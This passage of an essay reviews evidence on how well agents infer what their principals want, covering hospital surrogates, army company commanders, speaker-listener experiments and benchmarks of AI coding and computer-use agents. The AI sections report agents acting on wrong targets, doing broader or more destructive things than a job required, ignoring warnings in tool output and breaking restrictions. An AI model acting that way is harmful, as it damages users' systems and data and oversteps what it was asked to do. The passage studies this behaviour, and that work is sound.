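The correct answer is therefore whatever a patient who can still speak for herself says about a hypothetical illness. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers settle for this because they cannot find out what patients want once they are incapacitated. But a patient who has never thought about breathing machines may make up her mind as she reads the question, in which case she had no earlier preference for her husband to recover. If he answers wrongly, his error counts the same as that of a husband who forgot what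 his wife had told him she wanted. Asking patients the same questions again a few weeks later would help show how much of the apparent error comes from their own indecision.

The two-thirds figure may also overstate how well surrogates know what patients want, since in some scenarios nearly all patients choose alike. In a study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered choices about strokes, and the surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall. But kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance given how often each side says yes, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

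| Choice | Surrogate predicted correctly | Correct if the guess is always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| An ordinary clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In the first row, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. A stranger who answered "yes" for every patient would have been right 195 times, while the surrogates were right 192 times. The right-hand column benefits somewhat from hindsight, but anyone could have guessed that most people would prefer the drug to nothing. The surrogates' personal knowledge of the patients seems to have added very little.

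The evidence is mixed on whether discussing these decisions beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. In one of them, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate by 29 per cent on average. In another, with 60 pairs, surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which neither formal nor informal planning improved accuracy much. Discussion seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. If that is right, discussion leaves some families more confident but no better informed. A discussion led by somebody who knows which decisions are likely to come up may help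 more, but a study of 60 pairs is too small to establish this.

Written records can also fail to match what a principal wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports a study at several hospitals in which the orders in patients' records agreed with their expressed preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time. These patients had formed and stated a preference, so the failure came afterwards, in asking about it, recording it or updating the record.

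Surrogates also bring their own attitudes to the decision. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It attributes some of the errors to differences in the two partners' attitudes to risk. A husband may know that his wife dreads being dependent on others and still judge a one in ten chance of recovery worth taking because he would take it himself.

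Some researchers have proposed computer programs, called patient preference predictors, to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. These supporters wanted surrogates to keep the final say, and worried that hospitals might use the programs to refuse expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use a predictor because they decided by what was best for the patient, not by what she would have chosen. Some of the "errors" in accuracy studies may come from surrogates who, like these five, were not trying to choose as the patient would have.

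The stroke figures suggest that even a crude predictor could be as accurate as relatives when most patients want the same thing. When patients are evenly divided, it would need evidence about the individual patient. A program given only her age, sex and illness applies a default rule based on what most people like her want. A language model given her letters would come closer to inferring her own intent, if she had written something relevant.

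### Company commanders when the plan fails

An experiment with four active-duty US Army battalions tested how well subordinates act on their commander's stated intent when the plan no longer fits. Each battalion commander wrote an order for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent, and four company commanders wrote their own orders from it. An investigator then wrote two reports of how the battle was going. In one, something had stopped the companies from completing their mission. In the other, they had completed it easily and had to decide what to do next.

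The battalion commanders said what they would expect each company to do, and the company commanders said what they would do. With 16 company commanders and two reports each, there were 32 comparisons. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses (53 per cent) matched their intent.

The investigator thought this was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the expected action by luck. In another three, the planned action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander let it pass because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, only 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34 per cent. It seems right to exclude the three lucky matches, since those company commanders weren't acting on anything the battalion commander had conveyed. The other three are harder to dismiss, because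 the principal accepted them. Counting them gives 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent.

The experiment counted as correct what the battalion commander said on reading the report, so this too is a hypothetical intent that he may have formed on the spot. But there is better reason than in the hospital studies to think that the errors reflect missed evidence, because the researchers wrote the reports so that the statement of intent gave enough guidance. The company commanders who answered correctly referred to that statement, and those who answered incorrectly generally did not. Some kept to their assigned mission although events nearby had made it pointless. One planned to move his company without enough time, and the enemy would have caught it on the march. In a few cases the two commanders meant different things by a technical term such as "delay", which even careful rereading of the order would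 not have revealed.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. Sixteen people are too few to show that experience never helps, but the result is consistent with how poorly married couples did.

### Speakers who think they were clear

An agent who is unsure can ask, but he has to notice that he is unsure, or his principal has to notice that she was unclear. Experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues suggest that people are bad at noticing either.

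In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Anne Henly asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", where either person could be riding. The speakers expected their listeners to understand more often than they did. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not consistently make this mistake, so knowing the meaning can't fully explain it. Keysar told the University of Chicago Chronicle that speakers feel in control because they are the ones acting, much as people who choose their own lottery numbers think they are more likely to win. Even speakers whom the researchers had warned believed that their intonation had made the meaning clear. Speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity lay in a single word, perhaps because they could see that intonation wouldn't help.

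Listeners may overestimate understanding even more than speakers do. *Illusions of understanding*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes a later experiment by Keysar's group with Chinese speakers and listeners. The listeners thought they had identified the intended meaning 85 per cent of the time, and the speakers thought they had been understood 70 per cent of the time. These estimates were 41 and 26 percentage points too high, so the listeners were right about 44 per cent of the time. The researchers also played recordings of the speakers to 120 Americans, who had an English version of the phrases and their possible meanings. The Americans overestimated their understanding too, although they didn't know Chinese.

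Familiarity seems to make this worse, since people overestimate how well they have communicated even more with close friends. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Italians overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish, which resembles Italian, than to a Chinese dialect. By the same reasoning, a servant who has worked in a house for ten years may ask the housekeeper too few questions, while one who barely speaks her language checks everything.

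The speakers in the sentence experiments always had a definite meaning in mind, so unformed wishes cannot explain the results. But the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous sentences and gave listeners little to go on except the voice, so a low score is weak evidence that listeners interpret carelessly. The experiments are much better evidence about confidence, and they suggest that misunderstandings neither side notices, like the one over the word "aircraft" in Iraq, may be common.

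### Deleting "the old one"

Researchers who study AI agents can control the evidence more tightly. They can write a complete instruction, remove one piece of information, and rerun the task with everything else unchanged.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 on 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting a disused branch of a project's code or undoing a faulty release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The models worked in isolated copies of the systems and did not have to ask permission for each step.

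Clarity about the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target in full, the agent did the right thing and nothing more ("safe success") in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", safe success fell to 8.6 per cent and actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent. Vagueness about the action did less harm, reducing safe success from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent.

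Each job has exactly one correct target, which the researchers fixed in advance. If three branches are old and the user says "the old one", even a perfect interpreter may have no way of knowing which she means. The agent's fault is that it guessed when it should have asked, so the 75.1 per cent is not a measure of how badly these models infer intent. The 9.6 per cent is smaller but stronger evidence of poor interpretation, because those agents were given the target's full name. In 31.4 per cent of the runs with a named target, the agent also did something broader or more destructive than the job required, although the rules for what counts as too broad are somewhat debatable.

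The potential harm from a mistake also had little effect on whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0 per cent when it could have spread through a shared system. An agent with good judgment would have held back much more often in the second case, where a wrong guess does more harm.

How often the agents asked the user questions depended on the model and on the program that connected it to its tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 per cent of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2 per cent. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs inside its maker's program but in only 10.5 per cent inside another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's program gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions.

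Unclear wording explains only part of what goes wrong. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for a set of ordinary computer tasks to state what the scoring program would check. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6 to 68.1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2 to 73.1, and Kimi 2.5's from 50.8 to 55.5. Clearer wording removed about a quarter of GPT-5's failures and about a tenth of each of the other two models'. In some of those cases, the agent's reading of the original instruction may have been reasonable, since the scoring program accepts only the reading its author had in mind.

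### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent told to delete "the old one" can see that the instruction is incomplete, but it gets no such warning when the user forgets to mention a restriction. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of gap in 48 tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 in four programs, with 20,160 runs in total.

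| What the user left out | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal was ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| The goal was missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The restrictions were ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| The restrictions were missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The researchers got the zero in the last row by scoring the agents against restrictions the agents had never seen. How far this counts against the agents depends on the restriction. A competent assistant would probably stay out of a file of other people's passwords without being told, but nobody could guess that a particular user had put an ordinary-looking data source off limits. The score counts both as violations, so it doesn't distinguish a failure to apply common norms from a lack of evidence. The row above is more informative because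 the agents had some sign of a restriction, and they still broke it in more than half of the runs.

Answers to the agents' questions would have helped much more with missing goals than with missing restrictions. To estimate the effect, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent had asked for information with the average for the same task with full instructions. Success with a missing goal would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, but success with missing restrictions would rise only from zero to 3.2 per cent, because the agents seldom asked about restrictions. The estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes that every question gets a complete answer.

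Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did best when instructions were complete but came fourth and fifth when something was ambiguous or missing.

### Stopping at the right moment

An agent that asks about everything would do well on vague instructions but be useless for clear ones. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version, while the other has a single change that should make it refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous action or a tool that fails partway through. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing earns zero.

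Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 per cent. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33.0 per cent. The highest score was 69.4 per cent on tasks with a missing detail and 53.3 per cent on tasks with an ambiguous action. A computer log records whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's reply amounts to a refusal or a question.

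This study comes closest to isolating cases where agents missed evidence. In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only while working. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the warning had already appeared in a tool's output, and the agent carried on regardless. In another task, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that her rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They could have found the contradiction by reading the whole request.

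Newer models do not reliably do better. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models became better at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, and this mixed record is a reason to test them before assuming they have improved.

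### Teaching an agent to ask

How well agents recover what principals want depends partly on training. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed requirements from programming problems and let eleven coding agents question a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder spotted 66 per cent of the missing technical requirements in its first reply and had cleared up 95 per cent by the end of the conversation. So at least one model could find most of the gaps when the test encouraged it to look for them.

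In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge which questions are worth asking. From the same point in a conversation, they ran several continuations in which the agent asked a simulated user a particular question, and several in which it carried on as it normally would. They scored the question by the difference in success rates, so if the agent succeeded in three out of four continuations after asking and two out of four otherwise, the question scored 0.25. The agent learned from many such comparisons, and the researchers made new ones as it improved, because a question loses its value once the agent can manage without the answer.

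Learning what would affect its choice is a better target for an agent than learning as much as possible about the user. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't affect the choice, whereas asking when she has to arrive would settle it.

Training raised the agent's score on a set of travel tasks from 26.7 to 63.7 per cent, while the best alternative method scored 50.5. On a test of telling vague requests from complete ones, the trained agent scored 84.0 per cent and the best alternative 77.5. On another set of tasks with missing information, it cleared up every necessary point in only 34.9 per cent of cases but gave the right final answer in 48.4 per cent. It must therefore sometimes have answered correctly without settling everything it needed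 to know, like the company commanders who did the expected thing by luck.

The simulated users in this training always had a fixed goal, and the other tests of AI agents also start from a correct outcome that their designers chose, so none of them can show how an agent handles a principal who hasn't decided what she wants. A real user who asks an agent to delete "the old branches" may not have decided whether a branch from last month counts as old, and her answer may depend on whether the agent lists the branches before asking.
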